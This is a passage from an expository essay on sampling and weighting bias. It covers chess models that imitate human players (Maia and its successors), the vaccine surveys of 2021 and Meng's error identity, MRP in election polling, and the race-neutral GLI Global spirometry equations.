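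Maia's successors balance their data by skill level instead of by player. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. From every 20,000 games, the researchers kept at most 20 for each pairing of rating bands, which left 169 million of 5.14 billion. Sharing one network made the predictions more consistent across levels. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks.

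In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) re-sampled the training games for Maia-3 so that all skill levels had equal shares. Maia-3 predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy, against 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. Equal shares help a model learn about rare levels, but a baseline for Lichess as a whole would still need each level's true share. Within each level, frequent players would also still count for more.

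Weights also can't restore moves that the developers removed before training. All three generations of Maia leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so they model an average player who has time to think. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes clock times as inputs and includes these moves in its data. It beats Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble. Shuffling its clock inputs removes 4.3 points of the time-trouble advantage, so most of that advantage comes from the clock times.

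### What sampling restores

The direct remedy for committee play is to sample moves at temperature 1. In the example position, the program then plays the good move 40% of the time and each mistake 10% of the time, as the population does.

Sampling may also restore much of the difference between strong and weak players. When Tang and colleagues changed only the player's rating in Maia-2, the most probable move changed in at most 22% of positions. Players at very different levels therefore usually share the same most common move. Much of the difference between them probably lies in how often they play other moves, and a program that always plays the most common move leaves those out.

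This remedy lowers move-matching accuracy. In the example, always playing the good move matches a randomly chosen human 40% of the time, while sampling from exactly the right distribution matches only $0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2 = 22\%$ of the time. A second human from the same population would also match 22% of the time, so the committee scores higher for human-likeness than an actual human would.

Perplexity avoids this problem because it depends on the probability the model gave to the move the human played. A perplexity of 5 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely moves, so lower is better. Move matching and perplexity can rank models differently. For players rated below 1600, Maia 1100 matched more moves than Maia 1900 (51.5% against 48.5%) but had a worse perplexity on a different set of positions (5.05 against 4.44). Maia-2 improved on the original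 networks by both measures.

Over a whole game, independent draws can still mix several players, as they did in the forum. Suppose the example position, or one very like it, comes up twice. A real player who goes wrong both times repeats a favourite mistake, but two independently drawn mistakes match only one time in six.

A model can avoid this if its inputs include the earlier moves. After one mistake, it can infer which kind of player it is imitating and predict 40% for the good move and 60% for the same mistake again. If the model takes the whole game as input and fits the data perfectly, sampling one move at a time gives the same distribution of games as drawing one player and letting that player finish. Zhang and colleagues' models take the whole game as input. Maia-2 is given the current position but no earlier moves, while the original Maia is also given the previous six moves by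 each side, and Maia-3 the previous seven positions. These shorter histories give some information about who is playing, but probably not enough for the model to keep one style through a long game.

### Modelling one player at a time

The alternative is to model individual players, pick one of these models at random, and let it play the whole game. The first attempts fine-tuned a Maia model on a single player's games. According to *Matilda* (2026), this raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 games the fine-tuned model was often worse than the original. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have 5,000 games, so a population of such models would represent only the most active players.

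Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. Maia-2 represents each rating band by a list of numbers called an embedding. Maia4All first gives separate embeddings to a set of "prototype" players with long histories and retrains the network on their games. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches. The system then adjusts this average to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the network fixed.

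With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% for Maia-2 to 53.2%, and perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30. With 500 games, accuracy reached 53.7%. Given about 20 games, the matching network also identified the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. Players evidently have consistent habits, which a model of their whole rating band averages away.

Frequent players still have an outsized influence on Maia4All. Its prototypes are the most active players at each skill level, and it represents everyone else as a blend of them. The test players were active too. Tang and colleagues simulated short histories by cutting off long ones, and another of their tests used about 2,500 games from each player. The results show that 20 games from a regular player are informative. The method could work less well for someone who has only ever played 20 games, because their habits may be different.

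A model of an individual player must still sample its moves instead of always choosing the most probable one. In the example, each player's most frequent move is their favourite mistake, but they find the good move 40% of the time. A perfect model of one player that always chose the most probable move would make that mistake every time. For the player who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, always choosing the most probable move would make the model too strong.

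Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object to move accuracy on similar grounds, because it penalizes the natural variation in a person's play. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century and compared the distribution of each player's moves with the program's. To do this, they compress each move, represented by the board before and after it, to a point on a map, divide the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and calculate the share of the human's and the program's moves in each cell. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and at most 1.

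| Compared with the real player | Move accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, highest rating band | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 tuned to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Tuned Maia-2 with added search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | – | 0.046 |

Adding a search through possible continuations cut accuracy by almost half but brought the distribution of moves closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy alone measures style poorly. They acknowledge that the search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the divergence without making the play more like the player's.

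The grid can't rule this out, because it compares only totals. A program could put the right share of moves in every cell and still play most of them in the wrong positions. The best model's average divergence from its target, 0.101, also equals the smallest divergence between any two different players in the study, so the match is not especially close.

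## Vaccine surveys: very large samples that weights did not repair

A survey holds answers only from people who chose to respond, unlike a chess site's archive. In spring 2021, two very large American surveys overestimated how many adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine, even after weighting. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared both surveys, and a much smaller one, with the official count of first doses from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

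| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 every two weeks | about 1,000 per wave |
| Weighting variables | age, gender, state, and other attributes known to Facebook | age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, party |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

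The CDC's count also has errors, because states report some doses late. If it was off by 5%, the three surveys' errors could be as low as 14, 11 and 1 percentage points or as high as 20, 17 and 7. Any correction would shift all three by the same amount, so their order would not change.

The usual margins of error did not reflect how far off the estimates were. Delphi-Facebook's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, but its margin of error was only about a quarter of a point.

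### Why the smallest survey did best

A small sample was not an advantage in itself. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. Axios-Ipsos probably did better mainly because of how it found its respondents.

Facebook advertised its survey to a random sample of its users, and anyone who clicked on the advertisement could take part (*Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*). The Census Bureau had contact details for only about 81% of households, which it texted and emailed. It invited about a million people to each wave, and about 75,000 responded. Axios-Ipsos used a standing panel that Ipsos, a polling company, had recruited by post from a national list of addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panellists who had none. About half of those invited to each wave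 responded.

Its respondents therefore resembled the population before any weighting. In March, 35% of them had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. The unweighted shares were 14% in Household Pulse and 19% in Delphi-Facebook. Offline panellists were only 21 of the 995 respondents in one March wave, but they were 24 percentage points less likely to have had a vaccine, and dropping them would have raised the overall estimate by half a point.

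The choice of weighting variables mattered less. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted that Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, to match Delphi-Facebook's targets, its error grew by one point, to an overestimate of two. Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high at the time. (Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently, which may account for some of the gap.)

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for errors of this kind. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sets it out, each member $i$ of the population has an answer $Y_i$, here 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the survey recorded that member's answer and 0 if it didn't. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population, so that $E(R) = f$, the fraction of the population in the sample. The survey's average is the total of $R_iY_i$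 divided by the total of $R_i$, or $E(RY)/E(R)$. Its error is

$$\frac{E(RY)}{E(R)} - E(Y) = \frac{E(RY) - E(R)E(Y)}{E(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, Y)}{f}.$$

This is the covariance formula from the invented forum, applied to a survey in which each member supplies either one record or none.

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting gives

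$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between responding and the answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. The identity needs no assumption about how people came to respond, though it does take their answers to be truthful.

For 250,000 responses from a population of 255 million adults, $f$ is about 0.00098 and the middle term is about 32. If the correlation is 0.005 and half of all adults have had a vaccine, so that $\sigma = 0.5$, the error is $0.005 \times 32 \times 0.5$, or 8 percentage points.

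When 999 people in a thousand are missing from the data, the correlation between being vaccinated and responding has to be small, even if vaccinated people are much likelier to respond. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 11.4 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 8.2 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Vaccinated people are therefore 38% likelier to take part, and they make up 58% of the sample instead of 50%.

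### What 250,000 responses are worth

A random sample of $m$ people has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for $m$ gives the equivalent sample size, the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

$$m = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

With the numbers in the example, $m$ is about 39.

The equivalent sample size accounts for bias, so calculating it requires the true population value, whereas Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who responded.

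| | Responses | Kish's effective sample size | Equivalent sample size, mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | about 170,000 | about 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | about 16,000 | about 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | about 870 | about 140 |

The last column follows from the mid-May errors, with $\sigma$ taken as 0.5. The Axios-Ipsos figure is the least reliable, because chance alone can make one small survey's error unusually large or small. That survey did better in most weeks, and its 95% confidence interval included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

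Meng's own example is the 2016 presidential election. By a rough guess, all the late polls together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A large election survey showed a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, the combined polls would estimate his support only as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

More responses reduce the error only if they also narrow the gap between the response rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If Facebook showed its advertisement to ten times as many users, both rates would rise tenfold and the sample would still be 58% vaccinated. It would still be worth only 39 random responses, because the correlation $\rho$ would rise from 0.005 to 0.016. If $\rho$ stayed at 0.005, the larger sample would be worth about 400. The gap must narrow as a dataset approaches the whole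 population. At a correlation of 0.005, records on 80% of adults would be wrong by only an eighth of a percentage point.

The same caution applies to what Meng calls the law of large populations. For a fixed correlation, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population's size. In the 2016 election survey, Trump's actual vote share lay further outside the confidence intervals in states with more voters. But a bias of the same number of percentage points in every state would also produce that pattern, because larger states had larger samples and so narrower intervals.

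### Within-group selection

Weights change the identity in two ways. They replace $\rho$ with the correlation between the answer and each person's weight, which is zero for people who did not respond. Analysts hope this correlation will be smaller than $\rho$. Weights also replace the sample size with Kish's effective sample size, which is smaller and so makes the middle term larger. Weighting reduces the error if the correlation shrinks by a larger factor than the middle term grows.

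Suppose that half of the women aged 30 to 44 in some state have had a vaccine, and that they respond at the two rates in the example. Then 58% of those in the data are vaccinated. If the group is under-represented, each of its records might get a weight of 3. Vaccinated and unvaccinated women get the same weight, so the group's figure stays at 58%. The weight corrects the group's share of the sample, but not the excess of vaccinated women within the group.

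More generally, when weights give every group $g$ its true population share $\pi_g$, the error that remains is

$$\sum_g \pi_g \, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_g(R, Y)}{f_g},$$

which is the identity applied inside each group and then averaged. It is zero if, within each group, responding has nothing to do with the answer. Otherwise, weights for those groups leave it as it is.

The vaccine surveys had both kinds of error. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or race, and its weighted sample still had too many graduates and too many white adults. Household Pulse recorded vaccination rates from 39% among people with no education beyond high school to 67% among those with postgraduate degrees. In a rough calculation, applying these rates to Delphi-Facebook's mix of education levels instead of the population's raises the estimated vaccination rate by about 3 points. The same calculation for race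 adds less than half a point. Since Delphi-Facebook's estimate was at least 11 points too high in late March, most of the error must have come from elsewhere. Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

The error left after weighting looks like within-group selection, though misreporting could contribute. In the week to 20 March, Delphi-Facebook's weighted estimate of the share of adults vaccinated was 46%, while the official figure was 35.2%. If selection alone produced this gap, vaccinated adults would have to be nearly 1.6 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated adults of the same age, gender and state.

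Bradley and colleagues suggest political party and rural residence as likely causes, since both are related to vaccination and probably to whether people respond to surveys. Neither large survey used them in its weights. Household Pulse could not have used party, because US census agencies may not ask about political preference.

They also explain how the error could grow from a few points in January to 17 in May without any change in people's willingness to answer surveys. In January, vaccination depended mostly on eligibility. By May it depended on whether people wanted a vaccine, which may be more closely related to whether they answer a health survey. The surveys therefore got the trend wrong as well as the level.

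Delphi-Facebook's organisers had said that its main purpose was to compare places, periods and groups. In March its comparisons between states didn't work well either. The rank correlation between its ordering of the states and the CDC's was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical orderings. By May it was 0.78, so the comparisons between states had become more reliable while the national figure got worse.

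One remedy is to weight by a variable more closely related to the outcome. From June 2021, the AP-NORC survey panel weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count. A survey weighted this way can no longer measure vaccination, but it may produce better estimates of related behavior such as mask wearing.

### Xbox users and the 2012 election

Past votes served a similar purpose in one of the best-known successes of this kind. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll on the Xbox games console that collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. Mitt Romney, who lost the election, was ahead by a landslide in the raw answers.

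The researchers corrected them with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). They first divided the electorate into cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. This gives $2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 51 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 176{,}256$ cells, with an average of about two respondents each. Ordinary weighting would fail because many cells are empty and others contain only one person.

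The next step estimates support in every cell with a regression. One model predicts whether a person supports either major candidate, and a second predicts whether those who do support Barack Obama. In the second model,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + b_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{sex}} + b_{\text{age}} + b_{\text{race}} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of supporting Obama, $v$ is his share of the state's vote in 2008, and each of the eight characteristics has its own $b$. The model estimates each cell by adding up the separate effects of its characteristics. The estimate for older women in Ohio therefore uses data from all the older respondents, all the women and all the respondents in Ohio.

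The word "multilevel" refers to how the model estimates the $b$ terms. It assumes that the terms for the 51 states, for example, come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it learns the spread of that distribution from the data. This pulls estimates based on few people towards what the rest of the model predicts. In a simplified version with plain averages, a group with $n$ respondents gets

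$$\frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{its own average} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{the model's prediction},$$

where $k$ is the variance among individuals divided by the variance among groups. If individual answers have a variance of 0.25 and groups typically differ by 5 percentage points, $k$ is $0.25/0.05^2 = 100$. A state with 900 respondents then relies on its own data for 90% of its estimate, and a state with 25 for 20%.

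The last step, poststratification, averages the cells by their size in the target population:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the estimate for cell $j$ and $N_j$ is the number of voters in it. The researchers took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so the method used only information available before the 2012 election.

The day before the election, the estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 points. The average error across the states was 2.5 points. For women over 65, a tiny part of the Xbox audience, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

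The regression made it possible to use so many cells, but the choice of variables probably did the most to limit selection within groups. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) found that campaign events in 2012 changed who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. If Democrats stop answering after Obama has a bad debate, a poll weighted only by age and sex will show a fall in his support that didn't happen. A poll that also adjusts for party and past vote will mostly avoid this error.

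The identity implies that unequal response causes less error when people in a cell mostly agree. In a cell of liberal Democrats who voted for Obama in 2008, perhaps 95% support him again. If supporters are 38% more likely to respond, as in the vaccine example, they make up 96.3% of the cell's respondents, an error of 1.3 points. The same difference in response produced an error of 8 points in a group split evenly. Grouping people by party and past vote left little disagreement within cells for selection to distort, whereas people of the same age, sex and state still disagree widely about vaccines.

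The result is a single success in one election, where past vote was an unusually good predictor and its distribution in the population was known from a fairly recent count. Many survey questions have no predictor that good.

### One respondent with a very large weight

Four years later, another election poll showed what can happen when pollsters weight by many small groups without a regression. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran a daily tracking poll with a panel of about 3,000 people. It usually had Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton, while nearly every other poll had Clinton ahead.

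In October 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of the difference to a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who supported Trump. In some weeks his survey weight was 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest, according to the extract in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016). He could move Trump's national margin by one point and was enough on his own to lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits.

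His weight was so large because the pollsters matched the population on very small categories, such as men aged 18 to 21, who were about 3.3% of adult citizens (Peng, 2016, *The Dangers of Weighting Up a Sample*). The corrections multiply when someone belongs to several scarce categories.

If one person in a sample of 3,000 has a weight of 30 and everyone else has a weight of 1, that person accounts for about 1% of the total weight but reduces Kish's effective sample size from 3,000 to about 2,350.

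The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016) that his effect was often less than a point. It also mentioned a second young Black man with a large weight, who supported Clinton. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the university centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to cap the weights. Capping them would have left young people and Black voters under-represented, and he argued that the full weights gave an unbiased, though noisier, estimate.

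Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, rejects the claim that weighted estimates of this kind are unbiased, and argues that MRP ("Mister P") avoids the choice between capping the weights and leaving them alone. In the simplified formula above, with $k = 100$, the estimate for a group with one respondent moves only about 1% of the way from the model's prediction towards that person's answer. If the group is 1% of the population, that answer shifts the national figure by about a hundredth of a percentage point, plus a little through the estimates for related groups. With ordinary weights, the group's estimate is that one answer, so it can shift the national figure by a full point.

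Gelman adds that MRP can't help if a survey has too many supporters of one candidate within demographic groups, which turned out to be the poll's larger problem. Its final estimate had Trump ahead by 3 points, but Clinton won the popular vote by 2. Los Angeles Times' *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll 'did a great job. Shocking...'* (2017) explains why. The pollsters had sampled equally from the country's postal districts. Because rural districts have fewer people, the panel had too many rural residents. The weights gave it the right number of white women in their thirties, for example, but too many of those women lived in the countryside, where Trump was more popular.

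Weights could correct this within-group selection because the pollsters knew where their panellists lived and the census gives the rural share of the population. After they added rural residence to the weights, the final estimate had Clinton ahead by one point, according to USC Dornsife's *Understanding America Study*. They made this correction after the election, and had overlooked it earlier because pollsters don't usually weight by rural residence.

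Weighting by past votes also proved less reliable than the Xbox result might suggest. The poll weighted by how people said they had voted in 2012, but some people claim to have voted for the winner when they didn't. Matching their reports to the real result therefore leaves too few actual Obama voters in the weighted sample. Removing this weight generally moved the poll by one or two points. The Xbox poll also weighted by how people remembered voting in 2008, apparently without much harm.

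### Choosing a model for the average

MRP depends on a regression, and there are many to choose from. Researchers usually compare them by how well they predict individuals, but the model that predicts individuals best may not give the best estimate of the population.

Suppose a population has two equally sized groups. One model is 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second. Another is 3 points too high for both. The first model adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the average squared error for individuals and the second adds $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, so the second looks far better on that measure. But the first model gets the population average exactly right because its errors cancel, while the second model's average is 3 points too high.

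Weighting the individual errors to match the population doesn't change this, since the two groups in the example already have their true shares. The conflict arises because errors can cancel when a model's predictions are averaged, but a score for individuals doesn't reflect that cancellation.

Scoring models on the population average instead would require knowing that average, which the survey is meant to estimate. One substitute is to take the raw average in each cell and weight the cells by their population shares. But a model can match this figure perfectly by copying the raw averages, including the noise in cells with one or two people. Cross-validation reduces this problem by fitting the model to some respondents and calculating the substitute from the others.

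The held-out respondents come from the same survey. If vaccinated people in every cell are more likely to answer, both sets of respondents will contain too many of them, and a model that overestimates the vaccination rate by 8 points will pass the test.

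## Lung function: one normal range from four unequal groups

The official count of vaccine doses eventually showed how wrong the weighted surveys were, but no such count exists to check the baseline used in lung function tests. In spirometry, a common lung function test, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The machine measures the total volume, called the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume that comes out in the first second (FEV1). Healthy volumes vary with body size and age, so doctors compare the result with the prediction of a reference equation, a model fitted to healthy people that uses age, sex and height. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) point out in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that this prediction is a counterfactual for anyone who is ill. Nobody can measure how much a patient with damaged lungs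 would breathe out if healthy.

A reference equation supplies a predicted volume and a spread. The patient's z-score is the distance from the prediction in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{measured volume} - \text{predicted volume}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

By convention, the lower limit of normal is the fifth percentile of healthy people, at $z = -1.645$. Suppose an equation predicts 4.0 litres with a standard deviation of 0.5, ignoring the skew that the real equations allow for. The limit is $4.0 - 1.645 \times 0.5 = 3.18$ litres, so a patient who exhales 3.1 litres is below it. If another equation predicts 3.8 litres with the same standard deviation, the limit is 2.98 litres and the same result is normal. Such a change can affect a diagnosis, a disability payment, a place on a transplant list or a job as a firefighter.

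### Averaging before or after the fit

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international project, pooled measurements from 74,187 healthy people aged 3.5 to 95. *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025) gives their ancestry as 77.4% European, 11.1% Southeast Asian, 6.7% Northeast Asian and 4.8% African American. Each person counts once, so no individual dominates the data, but the European group does because of its size.

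GLI's 2012 equations handle the imbalance by predicting lung function separately for each of the four groups. For people of mixed, unknown or any other ancestry, a fifth option called "Other" gives the unweighted average of the four predictions for someone of the same sex, age and height.

The newer equation, GLI Global, applies to everyone. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) describes how the developers refitted the same data without race as an input and weighted the records so that the four groups would count equally. With a target share of 25% for each group, the usual reweighting formula gives each European record a weight of about 0.32 and each African American record a weight of about 5.2. If the weights depended on group alone, Kish's effective sample size would be about 26,000.

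"Other" and GLI Global both target a population split equally among four groups. No real population has that mix, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi see little evidence to support it. "Other" averages the groups after the fit, while GLI Global averages them during it. In the invented forum, both methods gave 26%. They give different answers here because a reference equation also has to describe how volume changes with age, and the mix of groups in the GLI data varies with age.

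### Weights that balance the total but not each age

GLI Global's developers gave each group one weight for each sex and used it at all ages. Europeans were most over-represented below the age of 20 and above 65. The data included no Northeast Asian children under 10, so that group's entire quarter of the weight went to people aged 10 and over. Graham and colleagues found that the weighted contribution of Europeans, who have the largest predicted volumes, therefore shrank through childhood and grew from the age of 25 to 95.

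In an example with two groups and two ages, group A has 300 young members who average 5.0 litres and 600 old members who average 4.0. Group B has 80 young members who average 4.2 litres and 20 old members who average 3.2. In both groups, old members average 1.0 litre less than young members. Since A has nine times as many members as B, weighting each B record nine times as heavily as an A record gives the two groups equal total weight.

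| Weights | A's share of the young | A's share of the old | Average of the young | Average of the old | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 97% | 4.83 | 3.97 | 0.86 |
| Equal totals for A and B | 29% | 77% | 4.44 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Equal within each age band | 50% | 50% | 4.60 | 3.60 | 1.00 |

With equal totals, the estimated decline is only 0.62 litres, further from the truth than the unweighted 0.86. The young average now comes mostly from B and the old average mostly from A, so the difference between them reflects both ageing and the difference between the groups.

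In general, let $s_g(a)$ be group $g$'s share of the weight at age $a$, and $m_g(a)$ its average volume at that age. The pooled average is $m(a) = \sum_g s_g(a)\, m_g(a)$, and its slope is

$$m'(a) = \sum_g s_g(a)\, m_g'(a) + \sum_g s_g'(a)\, m_g(a).$$

The first sum is the average of the groups' real rates of change. The second is zero if the shares stay constant, and otherwise it adds a slope that no group has. In the example, A's share rises by 47.5 percentage points and A's volumes are 0.8 litres larger, which accounts for the missing $0.475 \times 0.8 = 0.38$ litres.

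Setting the weights within each age band corrects this, as the last row of the table shows. But the 20 old members of B then carry half the weight of their band, which reduces its effective sample size from 274 to 77. In the GLI data, this correction would fail at both ends of the age range. No weight can represent the missing Northeast Asian children, and the only Northeast Asian man aged over 90 would carry a quarter of the weight for men of his age.

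Under the constant weights, each Northeast Asian man's record already counts 18.4 times as much as a European man's, so that man alone produces a spike in his group's contribution at ages 90 to 95. The 19-year-old in the 2016 election poll had a similar effect on the figures for young Black voters.

Graham and colleagues compared the predictions of GLI Global and the 2012 equations for women 163 cm tall and men 177 cm tall. From age 52, GLI Global predicts a slower relative decline in FVC than the 2012 equations. Averaged over ages 65 to 95, its yearly decline as a percentage of predicted FVC is 35% lower in women and 26% lower in men. Graham and colleagues suggest that the spike from the one man over 90 may partly explain why the distortion is smaller in men. In children, GLI Global understates growth. Its predictions roughly match the 2012 European ones up to age 8 but are about 8% lower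 by age 19.

If the predicted decline is too slow, healthy ageing can look like disease. In the example with equal totals, a healthy member of B whose volume falls from 4.2 to 3.2 litres drops from 95% of the predicted value to 84%. Doctors use the yearly fall in FVC to follow pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), so such an error could make a stable patient appear to worsen.

Graham and colleagues recommend "Other" as the replacement, since it also needs no decision about a patient's race. In the example, it gives 4.6 and 3.6 litres, with the right decline. But "Other" assumes that lung function declines at the same relative rate in all four groups. The 2012 curves for relative decline coincide at every adult age, which four separate sets of measurements would be very unlikely to produce, so the model probably fits one age curve and scales it up or down for each group. If older African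 American or Asian people decline at a different rate from Europeans, "Other" would not reflect the difference. The comparison with the European equation is more secure, because Europeans supply most of the records at those ages.

### How the curve can pass the highest group

A changing mix of groups cannot explain everything that Graham and colleagues found. For women over 78 and men over 91, GLI Global predicts a larger FVC than any of the four 2012 equations. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so in the example the old members' average cannot exceed group A's 4.0 litres, whatever the weights.

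The way the equation is fitted must therefore help raise the curve above the highest group. GLI Global fits a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to the whole age range, along with an effect of height, rather than calculating a separate average for each age and height. Graham and colleagues think the changing group mix distorted the spline, but they don't show how this raised it above the highest group, so any explanation of that step is inference.

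The spline may overshoot. As the European share rises through middle age, the pooled curve rises relative to each group's own curve. Because the spline is smooth, it may continue this trend into the late eighties, where there are few records to correct it.

Height could also contribute. Suppose old members of A average 4.0 litres at a height of 170 cm, old members of B average 3.2 litres at 160 cm, and volume rises by 0.05 litres per centimetre within each group. A model without group as an input attributes the whole difference between the groups to height. If everyone were exactly their group's average height, its slope would be 0.08 litres per centimetre, and it would predict 4.8 litres for someone 180 cm tall, compared with 4.5 on A's own line and 4.2 on B's. With ordinary variation in height, the slope would lie between 0.05 and 0.08, and the model would still predict larger volumes than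 A's line for people who are tall enough.

Two of Graham and colleagues' results are what one would expect if the changing group mix flattens the curve and the height effect lifts it. GLI Global passes all four groups at a younger age in taller people, while its error in relative decline is the same at every height. Refitting the equation with weights that vary by age would show how much of the excess remains.

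GLI's developers do not appear to have published a reply to Graham and colleagues. Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) answered an earlier letter from Wang (2023) about the equations in *Reply to the race arithmetic of the GLI Global Reference Equations*. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the developers maintain the weights have minimal impact. That may be right on average, since GLI Global fits the data about as well as "Other" does, but it could still have large errors at ages with few records.

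### The case for dropping race

The American Thoracic Society (2023) recommended replacing race-specific equations with an average one, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed its statement. The statement describes race as a social construct whose categories vary by place and period, which makes it a poor stand-in for ancestry. Nirav Bhakta, who led work on the statement, argues in UCSF Health's *New ATS Recommendation* that lung function varies so much within racial groups that separate equations offer only an "illusion of precision".

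According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, some race labels in the GLI data are people's own descriptions, while at certain sites the investigators assigned one category to everybody. All the data for the African American group came from the United States. Errors in these labels affect any weights based on them, so GLI Global still depends on the categories, although a doctor no longer has to choose one.

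Race-specific equations can also hide disease. If Black Americans have smaller lung volumes partly because of polluted air, hazardous work or poverty, an equation fitted to them treats that damage as normal. GLI included only people who reported no tobacco use or respiratory symptoms, but this would not exclude someone whose lungs grew less in childhood.

How much of the gap is damage? Every average equation contains an implicit answer, which Adibi and Sadatsafavi measure as

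$$\phi = \frac{\text{GLI Global prediction} - \text{group's 2012 prediction}}{\text{White 2012 prediction} - \text{group's 2012 prediction}}.$$

$\phi$ should be 0 if none of the gap reflects harmful exposures, because the group's own equation is then right, and 1 if all of it does. Using a US health survey of 9,878 adults, they found that GLI Global behaves as if exposures caused 62% of the difference in FEV1 between Black and White adults. Their team had earlier estimated the true share at 26.3%. For Asian adults, the corresponding figures were 39% and 6.6%. The estimates of 26.3% and 6.6% are probably too low, because a survey can account only for the exposures it recorded. Even so, the 62% comes from giving four groups equal weight and has no medical basis.

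The share of the gap attributed to exposures, $\phi$, is also unlikely to be the same at every age. In the two-group example, equal totals give $\phi = 0.29$ for the young and 0.77 for the old. By the same reasoning, when GLI Global's prediction exceeds the European one, as it does for FVC in women over 78, using it is equivalent to assuming that exposures explain more than the entire gap.

The strongest medical evidence for dropping race comes from patient outcomes. In studies that Adibi and Sadatsafavi review, Black and White people with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death, and race-specific equations were no better than the "Other" equations at predicting hospital admissions and deaths from lower respiratory disease. In *Author Reply* (2026), Cooper and Stanojevic, who both worked on GLI Global, cite nine studies that link race-neutral results more closely than race-specific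 ones to symptoms, flare-ups, abnormal scans or mortality.

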